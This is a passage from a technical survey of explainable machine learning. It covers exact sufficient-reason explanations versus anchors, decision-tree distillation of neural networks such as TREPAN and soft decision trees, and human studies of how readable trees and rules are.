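The result is {not, bad}. If the algorithm tries "not" and "bad" first, it can drop both and ends with {good}. Both results are minimal, but only {good} is the smallest. The difference in size can be much larger, since an input with d features can have one sufficient reason of size 1 and another of size d − 1.

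### Why queries are not enough

Proving by queries alone that a rule has no exceptions would mean testing every input the rule covers. A rule that fixes five of a model's 40 yes/no features covers about 34 billion inputs. A solver avoids testing them individually by reasoning about the model's formula, so exact methods are not model-agnostic.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) wrote such a formula for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small trees and choose the class with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint, such as "if the animal gives milk, add 0.3615 to the score for mammal". The solver looks for feature values that satisfy the rule and all these constraints but give another class the highest score.

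The paper's smallest example classifies zoo animals with seven trees, one per class, each with a single test. For a bear, the algorithm returns the rule "gives milk". This is easy to check by hand, because an animal that gives milk scores 0.3615 for "mammal" and no other class can score more than 0.2853.

For a pit viper, which the model classes as a reptile, the anchors software returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad satisfies all four conditions, but the model classes it as an amphibian. The model also doesn't use hair or teeth. The exact rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

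### How hard the problem is for different models

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes/no features. One kind, decision diagrams, generalises decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin.

| Task | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check that a rule has no exceptions | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
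| Decide whether some exact rule has at most k features | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count a rule's exceptions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows manageably with the size of the model. The other entries are classes of problems for which no known method is fast in every case, and Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP.

To check a rule against a tree, a program follows every branch that the rule leaves open and looks for a leaf with a different answer. For a linear model, it sets each free feature to its least favourable value and adds up the score. It can also easily find the smallest exact rule for a linear model: it frees features one at a time, starting with those that could lower the score least, and stops when freeing one more could change the class. In a neural network, the least favourable value of one feature can depend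 on all the others, so these methods don't work.

For a linear model, it is easy to prove that a rule has no exceptions, but hard to count the exceptions exactly if there are any. Sampling estimates their share well enough for most purposes.

These results describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that solvers often handle large NP-hard problems in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one widely used kind of optimisation problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

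### How often anchors have exceptions

Ignatiev and colleagues used their solver to check anchors for every distinct row of five datasets. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class and up to three tests on each path.

| Data | Features | Anchors with exceptions | Average anchor length | Average length of smallest exact rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
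| Loans | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Re-arrest (North Carolina) | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Re-arrest (COMPAS) | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The exact rules are longer, but a person can still read six conditions. Finding the smallest rule for German credit took about a minute on average, while dropping features one at a time took eight seconds but left nine conditions.

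This test is harsh on anchors, because a single exception among millions of inputs counts as a failure, while anchors are only meant to hold 95% of the time. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the test by pointing out that Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". But their formal definition clearly allows exceptions, so the share of exceptions is a fairer measure.

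In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated the precision of anchors for binarized neural networks. These networks are easy to write as logical formulas because their weights and activations can only be 1 or −1. The ones tested had about 25 neurons per layer. For 300 inputs from each dataset, the anchors software reported an average precision of about 0.99. The researchers compared this figure with their own estimate, which they calculated using a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a formula.

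| Data | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Re-arrest | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |

"Nearby" inputs differ from the original in at most half of the features the anchor leaves free. A gap of 0.34 means a typical income anchor held for about 65% of the possible inputs it covered.

The software's estimates may have been correct for its own samples. The anchor search fills in free features from real rows, while the counting program treats every combination of values as equally likely.

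### Exceptions that cannot happen

A solver can consider combinations of values that no real person has. The income data records both marital status and relationship, so a solver that treats these as independent will consider a husband who has never married. If a rule fails only in cases like that, the exception may not matter to anyone using it.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, searched training data for patterns with no exceptions, such as "husbands are married". They then let the solver ignore any input that broke one of these patterns. Across 24 public datasets, far more anchors passed the exact check:

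| Model | Exact anchors, all inputs | Exact anchors, plausible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision lists | 24% | 74% |
| Boosted trees | 14% | 73% |
| Binarized networks | 7% | 70% |

Ignoring implausible inputs also shortened the exact rules. On the income data, the average length of the smallest rule fell from 5.0 to 2.8 conditions for boosted trees and from 7.5 to 3.0 for binarized networks.

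The reply is largely right, since most of the failures came from inputs that probably never occur. But more than a quarter of the anchors had exceptions among plausible inputs. The patterns can also fail. On average, each held for over 99% of test rows, but the search found nearly 2,000 per dataset, so a real person could easily violate at least one and so fall outside the guarantee.

Background knowledge can also produce a rule that is correct but misleading. Yu and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. Suppose we know that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. For an input with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, "c = 0" is then a sufficient reason for the output 1, even though it is the only one of the three values that counts against that output.

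### What an imperfect rule can rule out

The theorem by Günther and colleagues mentioned earlier gives a different argument for exact rules. It concerns someone who knows only the model's prediction at x and the class the model belongs to, such as decision trees. An explanation is uninformative if, for every n, learning it almost surely lets this person rule out no additional patterns of predictions on n other random inputs.

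The negative result for anchors with exceptions assumes numerical features with a positive probability density, so every individual input has probability zero. The trees split on one feature at a time and can have any depth, and the anchor is reported with its exact precision.

A precision of exactly 1 avoids the problem because every input in a region then has the same class. Limiting the depth also helps, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. A large enough sample can use up all the leaves, leaving none to adjust the anchor's precision. But this argument needs about 2ᴷ inputs, or about a million for a depth of 20, so an "informative" anchor may still reveal very little.

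The negative result also depends on the assumption about numerical features. With yes/no features there are finitely many inputs, so a large enough sample can include every input the rule covers. The stated precision then limits which labels are possible. The result therefore doesn't apply to the two-word model, or to any text model that only checks which words are present.

Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other explanations. The gradient at x is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because the function can change direction immediately beyond x. The gradient becomes informative if there are known limits on both its size and how fast it changes.

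SHAP, which gives each feature its average effect when added to different sets of known features, is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth. Apart from the model's average output, SHAP values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact value with x, the input being explained. A random sample of numerical inputs almost never contains such an input.

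Collecting more explanations does not change these negative results. They hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors do not overlap.

### Short rules with few exceptions

If a few exceptions are acceptable, a program can find short rules using only queries to the model. Blanc and colleagues proved this for models with yes/no features, using certificate complexity. A certificate is any set of an input's features whose values determine the model's output, and the input's certificate complexity is the size of its smallest certificate.

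In the model with "good", "not" and "bad", the presence of "good" is enough to determine the output. A text without "good" needs a rule about two words, such as the absence of both "good" and "not". If all eight combinations are equally likely, the average certificate complexity is 1.5. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) uses the maximum over all inputs instead, which is 2 here.

The theorem by Blanc and colleagues applies to an input drawn uniformly at random from all combinations of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm returns a rule with an error rate of at most ε. The bound on the rule's length depends on the average certificate complexity, ε and δ, but not on the number of features. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features.

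The algorithm builds the rule one feature at a time, as the anchor search does, but it chooses features by noise sensitivity, the chance that the output changes when each feature has a small probability of getting a new random value. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature that would reduce noise sensitivity most if its value were known, and fixes that feature at its value in the input.

The difference shows in the earlier model that classes a text as positive if it contains both of two words or neither. Fixing one of the two leaves precision at 1/2, so a greedy anchor search may add every irrelevant word before either of them. Noise sensitivity identifies the right words. If each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, the output changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two words cuts this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant word leaves it at 9.5%.

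Each rule is a path through a decision tree that approximates the model. The algorithm computes only that path, because the whole tree may have too many leaves to build. The proof relies on a theorem by Smyth, which implies that a model with small certificates has a shallow tree that approximates it well, so each path is short.

The result is mainly theoretical. Multiplying out the bounds in the proof gives a rule length that grows with the 30th power of 1/ε, a factor of about 10³⁹ for an error rate of 5%. No model has that many features, so the theorem does not guarantee a short rule in practice. It also assumes that all combinations of features are equally likely, including impossible ones such as a husband who never married.

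In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) use the distribution of the real data instead. They look for the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same with at least a chosen probability while the other features vary as they do among real cases that share the fixed values. They also extend the set to a rule with ranges, such as "aged 30 to 60".

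An anchor only has to reach its precision on average over such a range, so it could be wrong about nearly everyone over 58. Amoukou and Brunel's rule has to reach the chosen probability at every age in the range. But they estimate these probabilities with a random forest, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) instead works from the model's own structure, for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some decision diagrams.

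### How far exact methods reach

For small models of tabular data, exact methods can be faster than anchors. In the 2022 experiments by Yu and colleagues, computing a rule for boosted trees took about 0.08 seconds with an exact method and 0.35 seconds with anchors. For binarized networks, the times were about 0.2 and 11 seconds. The boosted models had only 25 trees per class, and the largest network had 64 neurons in its widest hidden layer.

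Finding such rules is much harder for ordinary deep networks, and recent methods use approximations that preserve the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) replaces the network with a smaller one, built so that any rule that suffices for the small network also suffices for the original. The first rule may be longer than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the small network and shortens the rule.

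*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) calculates bounds on how far the network's output can move and discards features that the bounds show to be irrelevant. Because the bounds are cautious, the rule can keep features it does not need, and the paper also measures how far the rule could be from a minimal one. It reports shorter rules and lower running times than VERIX+, an earlier exact method, on networks that are medium-sized to large by the standards of network verification, not of language models.

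*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers an easier kind of network, which processes each feature separately and adds up the results. As in a linear model, the least favourable value of each feature does not depend on the values of the others.

Exact rules for neural networks often guarantee less than the definition at the start of this section requires. The verifier checks only inputs whose free features stay within a set distance of their original values. For a photograph, such a rule might guarantee that making the other pixels slightly lighter or darker will not change the prediction, but the guarantee does not cover images where the rest of the picture is completely different.

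## Distilling a whole network into a decision tree

A sufficient reason covers only the inputs that share its feature values, so it would take many of them to describe a whole model. A decision tree trained on the model's outputs gives an answer for every input. For the two-word model, the small tree described earlier does this with three leaves:

- Does the review contain "bad"?
  - No: negative (0.4)
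  - Yes: does it also contain "not"?
    - No: negative (0.1)
    - Yes: positive (0.9)

The simplest way to distil a network into a tree is to run the network on its training inputs, replace the true labels with its predictions, and train an ordinary decision tree on the relabelled data. This is still common. *ReasonX*, for example, does it in five lines of code, with a tree limited to depth 3.

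A standard program such as CART builds the tree greedily from the top. At each node, it tries every test on a single feature and keeps the one that best separates the classes. It often measures the separation by Gini impurity, the chance that two random inputs at a node belong to different classes. With the review shares assumed earlier, the two-word model has an impurity of 0.095 before any test. Testing for "bad" lowers the average impurity by 0.020 and testing for "not" lowers it by 0.015, so the tree tests for "bad" first.

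Each test splits the data, so the lower tests are fitted to few examples. If a tree starts with 400 training inputs and splits them evenly, a node four levels down has only 25. Rare cases can also be missing. A sample of 20 reviews has a 36% chance of containing none with both "not" and "bad", and the fitted tree would then be a single leaf that always answers "negative". But anyone who can query the network can generate more examples, and the methods below use this in different ways.

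### TREPAN

TREPAN, which dates from 1995, asks the network for new labels at each node of the tree. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. Label the training inputs with the network's answers and start with a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where a new test could add the most fidelity.
3. If the leaf has fewer than 1,000 examples, invent more inputs that satisfy every test on the path to it, and run the network on them.
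4. Use these examples to choose a test, and split the leaf in two.
5. Query the network further at each new leaf. If there is less than a 5% chance that the leaf's main class makes up under 95% of its inputs, never split that leaf again.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no leaf is worth splitting or the tree has 15 tests.

In step 2, TREPAN scores each leaf n by

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A leaf with a reach of 30% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.03. It goes ahead of a leaf with a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50%, which scores 0.025. If the tree has to stay small, this order puts its few tests where they should help most.

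TREPAN can also combine several features in an m-of-n test, which is satisfied when at least m of n conditions are true. The search begins with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. In the two-word model, it would start with "bad", add "not" and raise m to 2. The single test "at least 2 of {bad, not}" then reproduces the model's classes with two leaves instead of three.

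These tests make a tree smaller, but each is harder to read. For example, "at least 3 of these 6 conditions" can be met by any of 20 different sets of three conditions.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on small networks with a single layer of up to 40 hidden units.

| Task | Fidelity | Agreement if errors were unrelated | Tests in the tree | Conditions in those tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
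| Heart disease | 94.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 80.5% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 86.5% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional voting | 95.9% | 84.4% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

The third column is a rough baseline, calculated from the accuracy of the tree and the network on each task, for how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two competent models tend to fail on the same hard cases, so a real control would probably show more agreement. By this standard, the tree for heart disease is a good copy and the one for promoters is not very impressive.

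The trees were also more accurate than those the standard program C4.5 learned from the true labels. On heart disease, TREPAN's tree was right 81.8% of the time and C4.5's 71.0%. On protein-coding DNA, the gap was only about one percentage point, but C4.5 used 155 tests to TREPAN's ten. The experiment does not show how much of TREPAN's advantage came from the extra queries, because C4.5 never saw the network's answers.

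### Sampling along each path

TREPAN invents inputs by drawing each feature separately, in line with how often its values occur in the training data. It can therefore produce combinations that never occur together, such as the husband who has never married. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, reduce this problem by first fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs:

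p(x) = Σ_j φ_j · Π_i N(x_i; μ_ji, σ_ji).

Each component j is a cluster of inputs, and φ_j is its share of all inputs. N is a bell curve with mean μ_ji and standard deviation σ_ji for feature i. The features are independent within a cluster, but the mixture can still reproduce much of the link between age and income if, for example, one cluster contains younger applicants with low incomes and another contains older applicants with high ones.

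The tests on the path to a leaf set a lower limit s_i and an upper limit t_i on each feature. To draw an input for that leaf, the method picks cluster j with probability proportional to

φ_j · Π_i [ Φ((t_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) − Φ((s_i − μ_ji)/σ_ji) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The product is the share of the cluster that lies within the limits. The method then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits, so every draw reaches the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and throws away the inputs that miss. If only one input in 1,000 reaches a leaf, it discards nearly everything.

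For each leaf, the method draws n inputs, labels them with the model and finds the test with the largest gain,

G = H(leaf) − H(left) − H(right).

H is the Gini impurity at a node multiplied by the probability of reaching it. The method repeatedly splits the leaf with the largest gain until the tree reaches the size the user chose.

Bastani and colleagues prove that this tree converges to what they call the exact greedy tree, T*. This is the tree that the same procedure would build if it knew every probability exactly. For any ε and δ, there is a sample size n for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

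Pr[ T(x) = T*(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof assumes that the inputs have a continuous, bounded density on a limited range and that no two tests tie for the best gain.

The theorem is about sampling error, so it does not guarantee high fidelity. T* has the same fixed size as T, and a small T* can be a poor copy of the network. It also may not be the best tree of its size. For example, a greedy tree fitted to the two-word model's scores instead of its classes tests for "not" first, because this reduces the squared error most. It then needs four leaves to match the model, while a tree that tests for "bad" first needs only three.

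Vidal and Ferry point out that optimal-tree solvers could run on a network's outputs instead of the true labels. But *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that distilling a model into a decision tree is NP-hard for a method that can only query the model. The paper's polynomial-time algorithm also uses the network's internal representation, and assumes that this representation encodes the tree's intermediate steps in a simple linear form. In *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, Bastani and colleagues defend the greedy approach because it is faster and, they believe, closer to how people reason.

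### Results with trees of 31 nodes

Larger trees usually have higher fidelity, so a fair comparison needs trees of the same size. Bastani and colleagues limited every tree to 31 nodes, or 15 tests and 16 leaves. They compared their method with CART trained on the model's outputs for the original training inputs. The first three rows give F1 scores against the model's outputs, where 1 is a perfect match.

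| Model | CART | Sampling along each path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, breast cancer | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Random forest, wine origin | 0.890 | 0.938 |
| Neural network, wine origin | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Cart-pole control policy | 83.8% agreement | 86.8% agreement |

Sampling gave the better copy every time, but the difference for the neural network is too small to mean much, since the dataset has only 178 wines.

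In the cart-pole task, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The new method's tree and CART's tree differed by only three percentage points in their agreement with the policy, but when they controlled the cart themselves, the new method's tree earned a reward of 190.0 and CART's earned 35.6. The original policy earned 200. The gap is probably so large because fidelity counts every disagreement equally, while a wrong push in some situations can make the pole fall. For a model that acts repeatedly, average agreement can therefore be a bad guide to whether the surrogate has captured the decisions that matter.

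A seven-node tree scored 152.3. It pushed the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity was at least −0.286 and its angle at least −0.071. This is an unusually good case for a tree, because a rule with two conditions accounts for most of the policy's behavior.

Neural networks can be harder to copy than random forests trained on the same data. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), another version of the work, distilled models that predict students' grades out of 20. Measured against the predictions of the model it copied, the tree's mean squared error was 0.40 for the forest and 4.27 for the network, so it typically missed the network's prediction by about two grade points. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, however, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.29 and 2.37.

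Even imperfect trees helped to find faults. Some of the wine networks performed very well and others badly. Bastani and colleagues found that a test on chlorides in the top three layers of an extracted tree almost always meant a bad network, and no tree from a good network contained one. They also trained a random forest to predict whether a patient's cancer would return within two years, and gave it an invalid feature, the time until the cancer returned. The feature appeared in all ten of the seven-node trees they extracted, and six of them tested it first.

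### Whether another run gives the same tree

Extracting a tree again with new random queries may put a different test at the top, even though the top test looks like the most important fact about the model. Bastani and colleagues measured this on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. They extracted ten trees and compared every pair, counting the share of matching positions with exactly the same test. The average share was 0.52 with 2,000 samples and 0.67 with 20,000, so about a third of the tests still differed at the larger sample size. For born-again trees, the averages were 0.22 and 0.25.

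Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, check each test before accepting it. Their method estimates the probability that a fresh set of queries would favour a different test at that node. If this probability, p, is above a chosen limit α, the method increases the number of queries from n to

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²,

where z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For example, going from p = 0.2 to α = 0.05 takes about 3.8 times as many queries.

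The required number of queries can become enormous if two tests are nearly equally good. In the two-word model, if all four combinations are equally common, "not" and "bad" each lower class impurity by 0.125, so no number of queries can settle which should come first. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the number of queries, and the method takes whichever test is ahead when it reaches the limit. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) concludes that a reproducible structure is computationally infeasible for very complex surrogates.

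An unstable tree can still have high fidelity. For example, a tree can test either "not" or "bad" first and reproduce the two-word model's classes perfectly. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a tree replaces the model, it shows how the system makes its decisions even if chance determined the tree's structure, but a tree used to learn about the original model needs to be reproducible.

### Soft decision trees

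Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, abandon both single-feature tests and greedy growth. They choose the tree's size first and then train all its tests together by gradient descent. Each test i looks at every feature and sends the input to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ( β(w_i · x + b_i) ).

Here w_i is a filter (a list with one weight per feature) and b_i is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how sharply that probability changes. One such test can reproduce the classes of the two-word model. If both words have a weight of 1 and the constant is −1.5, the sum is positive only when both words are present.

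Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed set of class probabilities, Q^ℓ, which do not depend on the input. Let P^ℓ(x) be the probability that input x reaches that leaf, which is the product of the branch probabilities along the path. The loss for one input is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) · Σ_k T_k · log Q^ℓ_k,

where T_k is the target probability of class k. (The paper prints an extra logarithm outside the sum, but that would mean taking the logarithm of a negative number. The version here follows the description in its text.) The targets combine the true labels with the network's output probabilities, which carry more information than a label. For an untidy 3, the network might give 0.8 to "3" and 0.2 to "8", which tells the tree that the two digits look alike.

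Without a further penalty, training tended to get stuck with tests that sent almost every input the same way. The gradient at such a test is close to zero, so it hardly changes. Frosst and Hinton therefore calculate the average share of inputs that each test sends right, counting each input by its probability of reaching the test:

α_i = Σ_x P^i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P^i(x).

They then add the balance penalty

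C = −λ Σ_i [ 0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i) ].

A test that divides its inputs equally contributes 0.69λ, while one that sends 99% of them the same way contributes 2.31λ. Unbalanced splits may be appropriate lower in the tree, for instance if one of two remaining digits is much more common, so the strength λ halves with each level of depth.

To make a prediction, the tree uses only the leaf with the highest path probability. Averaging all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every test in the tree.

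| Data | Depth | Soft tree, true labels only | Soft tree, distilled | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 (who wins) | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter (capital letters) | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation helped on all three tasks, but the MNIST tree still made about four times as many errors as its network, and the Letter tree made more than four times as many as the ensemble of networks it was distilled from.

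These figures all measure accuracy, not fidelity, which suits Frosst and Hinton's purpose because they propose using the tree in place of the network. But the figures do limit the possible fidelity. On MNIST, the tree and the network must both be right on at least 95.97% of the test images, and they must disagree on at least 2.45%, the difference between their accuracies. The tree's fidelity is therefore between about 96.0% and 97.6%. On Letter, the same calculation gives a range of 76.9% to 85.1%, so the tree disagrees with the networks on at least one letter in seven.

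The MNIST tree is also hard to read. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 tests, and each test applies a filter with 784 weights, one per pixel, for a total of 199,920 weights. A single prediction uses eight filters, or 6,272 weights.

The tree is a little easier to understand than these numbers suggest, because a reader can view each filter as a picture. Frosst and Hinton show a smaller MNIST tree, of depth 4, in which one of the lowest tests only has to tell a 3 from an 8, and its filter detects the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. In the Connect 4 tree, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. But a reader would have to interpret hundreds of such pictures to understand the depth-8 tree, and filters for tabular data can't be viewed as pictures.

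### Which inputs to query

A tree trained on a network's answers to badly chosen queries can misdescribe the network. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a network that predicts whether credit card clients in Taiwan will default. The dataset has 23 features and 30,000 clients. Marton and colleagues imagined an auditor who can query the network but cannot see the confidential client data. They invented 10,000 clients by drawing each feature from a randomly chosen distribution, and trained a tree of depth 3 on the network's predictions for them.

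The tree agreed with the network on 82.7% of the invented clients but only 25.3% of the real ones. The tree split first on whether a past payment was above 373,000, and it predicted no default for every client above that amount. Only six of the 30,000 real clients met that condition, while 29,928 ended up in a single leaf that predicted default. The auditor would conclude that large payments drive the network's decisions, and the high fidelity on invented clients would seem to confirm it.

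The error came from where the queries were placed, so adding more did not help. TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues base their invented inputs on the training data, so they should be much less prone to this error, but this auditor could not use either.

Marton and colleagues train a second network, called an I-Net, to produce a tree from the original network's weights instead of from queries. They train it on the weights of thousands of small networks, which they first train on artificial data. Because the I-Net needs the original network's weights, the method is not model-agnostic. Across eight datasets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for trees built with the best of three methods for generating inputs.

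On the credit data, the I-Net's tree had a fidelity of 75.8%, hardly better than the roughly 75% a tree would get by always predicting "no default". That baseline follows from the bad tree's fidelity of 25.3%. The bad tree predicted default for all but seven clients, which implies that the network predicts default for only about a quarter of them. The I-Net's tree does begin with a more sensible test than the bad tree, checking whether the client's last payment was at least three months late.

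A small sample of real inputs can miss rare cases, such as the phrase "not bad". A sensible compromise is to train the tree on both real and invented inputs and report its fidelity on real inputs it has not seen. An auditor who cares about a rare group should report fidelity for that group separately.

Some methods guarantee a tree's fidelity, but only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the queries. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate how many queries a tree needs for its fidelity to exceed a chosen level with a chosen probability. They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that fill in blanks. The trees had to predict whether the model would choose "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's birth period, birthplace and occupation. For at least 80% fidelity with 90% confidence,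 a tree with three tests needed 124 queries if it agreed with the model on all of them, or 277 if it disagreed on up to ten.

The trees showed clear gender bias, and half of the rules they produced led from "nurse" to "she". But the guarantee adds little here, because the template allows only 360 different sentences and it would be simpler to query them all and count the disagreements. For larger problems, anyone who can query the model can test the finished tree on 1,000 fresh inputs and measure its fidelity on their distribution to within about three percentage points.

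## What people can read and predict from an explanation

A surrogate can match a model closely and still explain nothing if nobody can follow it. Researchers usually measure readability by simulatability, which is whether a person can work out a model's output for a new input by hand in a reasonable time. Hase and Bansal (2020) test this in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of that input. Nobody can work through an opaque model by hand, so for such models the tests measure how much an explanation improves people's predictions.

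Reading one path of a tree is much easier than understanding the whole tree. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the difficulty of a path by the number of tests on it, and the difficulty of the whole tree mainly by the number of leaves. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs ten tests per prediction, but someone who wants to know every way an applicant can be refused may have to read hundreds of paths.

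### Experiments on the size of trees and rules

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 69 researchers, staff and students in computing about trees that classify animals. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. Of the respondents, 52 finished all 98 questions.

| Task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Find the tree's answer for one animal | 97.6% |
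| Say which features would have to change to get another class | 87.7% |
| Check a general statement against the tree | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% |

The depth of the leaf a question was about mattered most. When people classified one animal, a deeper leaf significantly slowed them in 13 of 18 comparisons, but they made no more mistakes. The total number of leaves mattered more when people judged a whole tree. Across the 11 trees that respondents rated, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth.

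The last task in the table is closest to what an auditor does with a surrogate because it involves searching the tree for something unexpected. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, even though no tree had more than 11 leaves. Data mining experts got 89% right and students got 64%.

Both the size of a tree and the names used in it affected how easy it was to read. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92, and meaningful feature and class names to meaningless ones by 1.54. A small surrogate whose tests use obscure features may therefore be no easier to read than a larger one with familiar features.

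*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people on lists of if–then rules with 2, 5 or 10 lines. The rules described the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line slowed correct answers by about a second, although the effect was clearly significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept the rules relied on added about six seconds. Neither extra lines nor new concepts significantly affected accuracy.

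People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out in full than when it was defined once and then referred to by name. Naming a combination of features makes rules shorter but may not make them quicker to read.

These results come from people who were already fairly good at the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

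An explanation's format matters as well as its size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared how quickly, accurately and confidently people used a classifier presented as a decision table, a tree or rules. Piltaver and colleagues report that the results favoured decision tables, but all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats.

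None of these experiments supports a particular limit on readable size. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) takes its limit of 5 to 9 conditions per explanation from earlier literature and does not test it. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, people handled ten lines without a clear loss of accuracy. Lage and colleagues mention the claim that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but a reader with the rules on the page does not have to remember them all.

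The experiments also tested only sizes well below those at which a limit might appear. On average, respondents rated every tree in the 2016 study as easier than "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees. At one second per line, a single question about 1,000 lines would take about 17 minutes, but nobody has shown that the rate holds at that size.

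*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a study that trained people to use trees to spot suspected cancer, then built a model that predicts how well people will understand a given tree. This approach is more flexible than a fixed limit. Choosing trees with the model improved understanding and classification on a second dataset, about Crohn's disease.

### When people can see the formula

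Even a model simple enough to calculate by hand may not help people predict its outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Only some of them saw its formula. In the first two experiments, which had 1,250 and 750 participants, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

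People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's outputs best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The comparison with the no-formula group was unplanned, but the result was the same in both experiments. The eight-feature model was simulatable in principle, since anyone can add up eight terms with a calculator, but most participants probably did not do the arithmetic.

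Seeing the formula also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference essentially disappeared. This suggests that people using a transparent model still need a warning when an input is unusual. But the participants were members of the public, and a specialist checking the model might have noticed that the formula ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

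### Predicting a model from LIME and anchors

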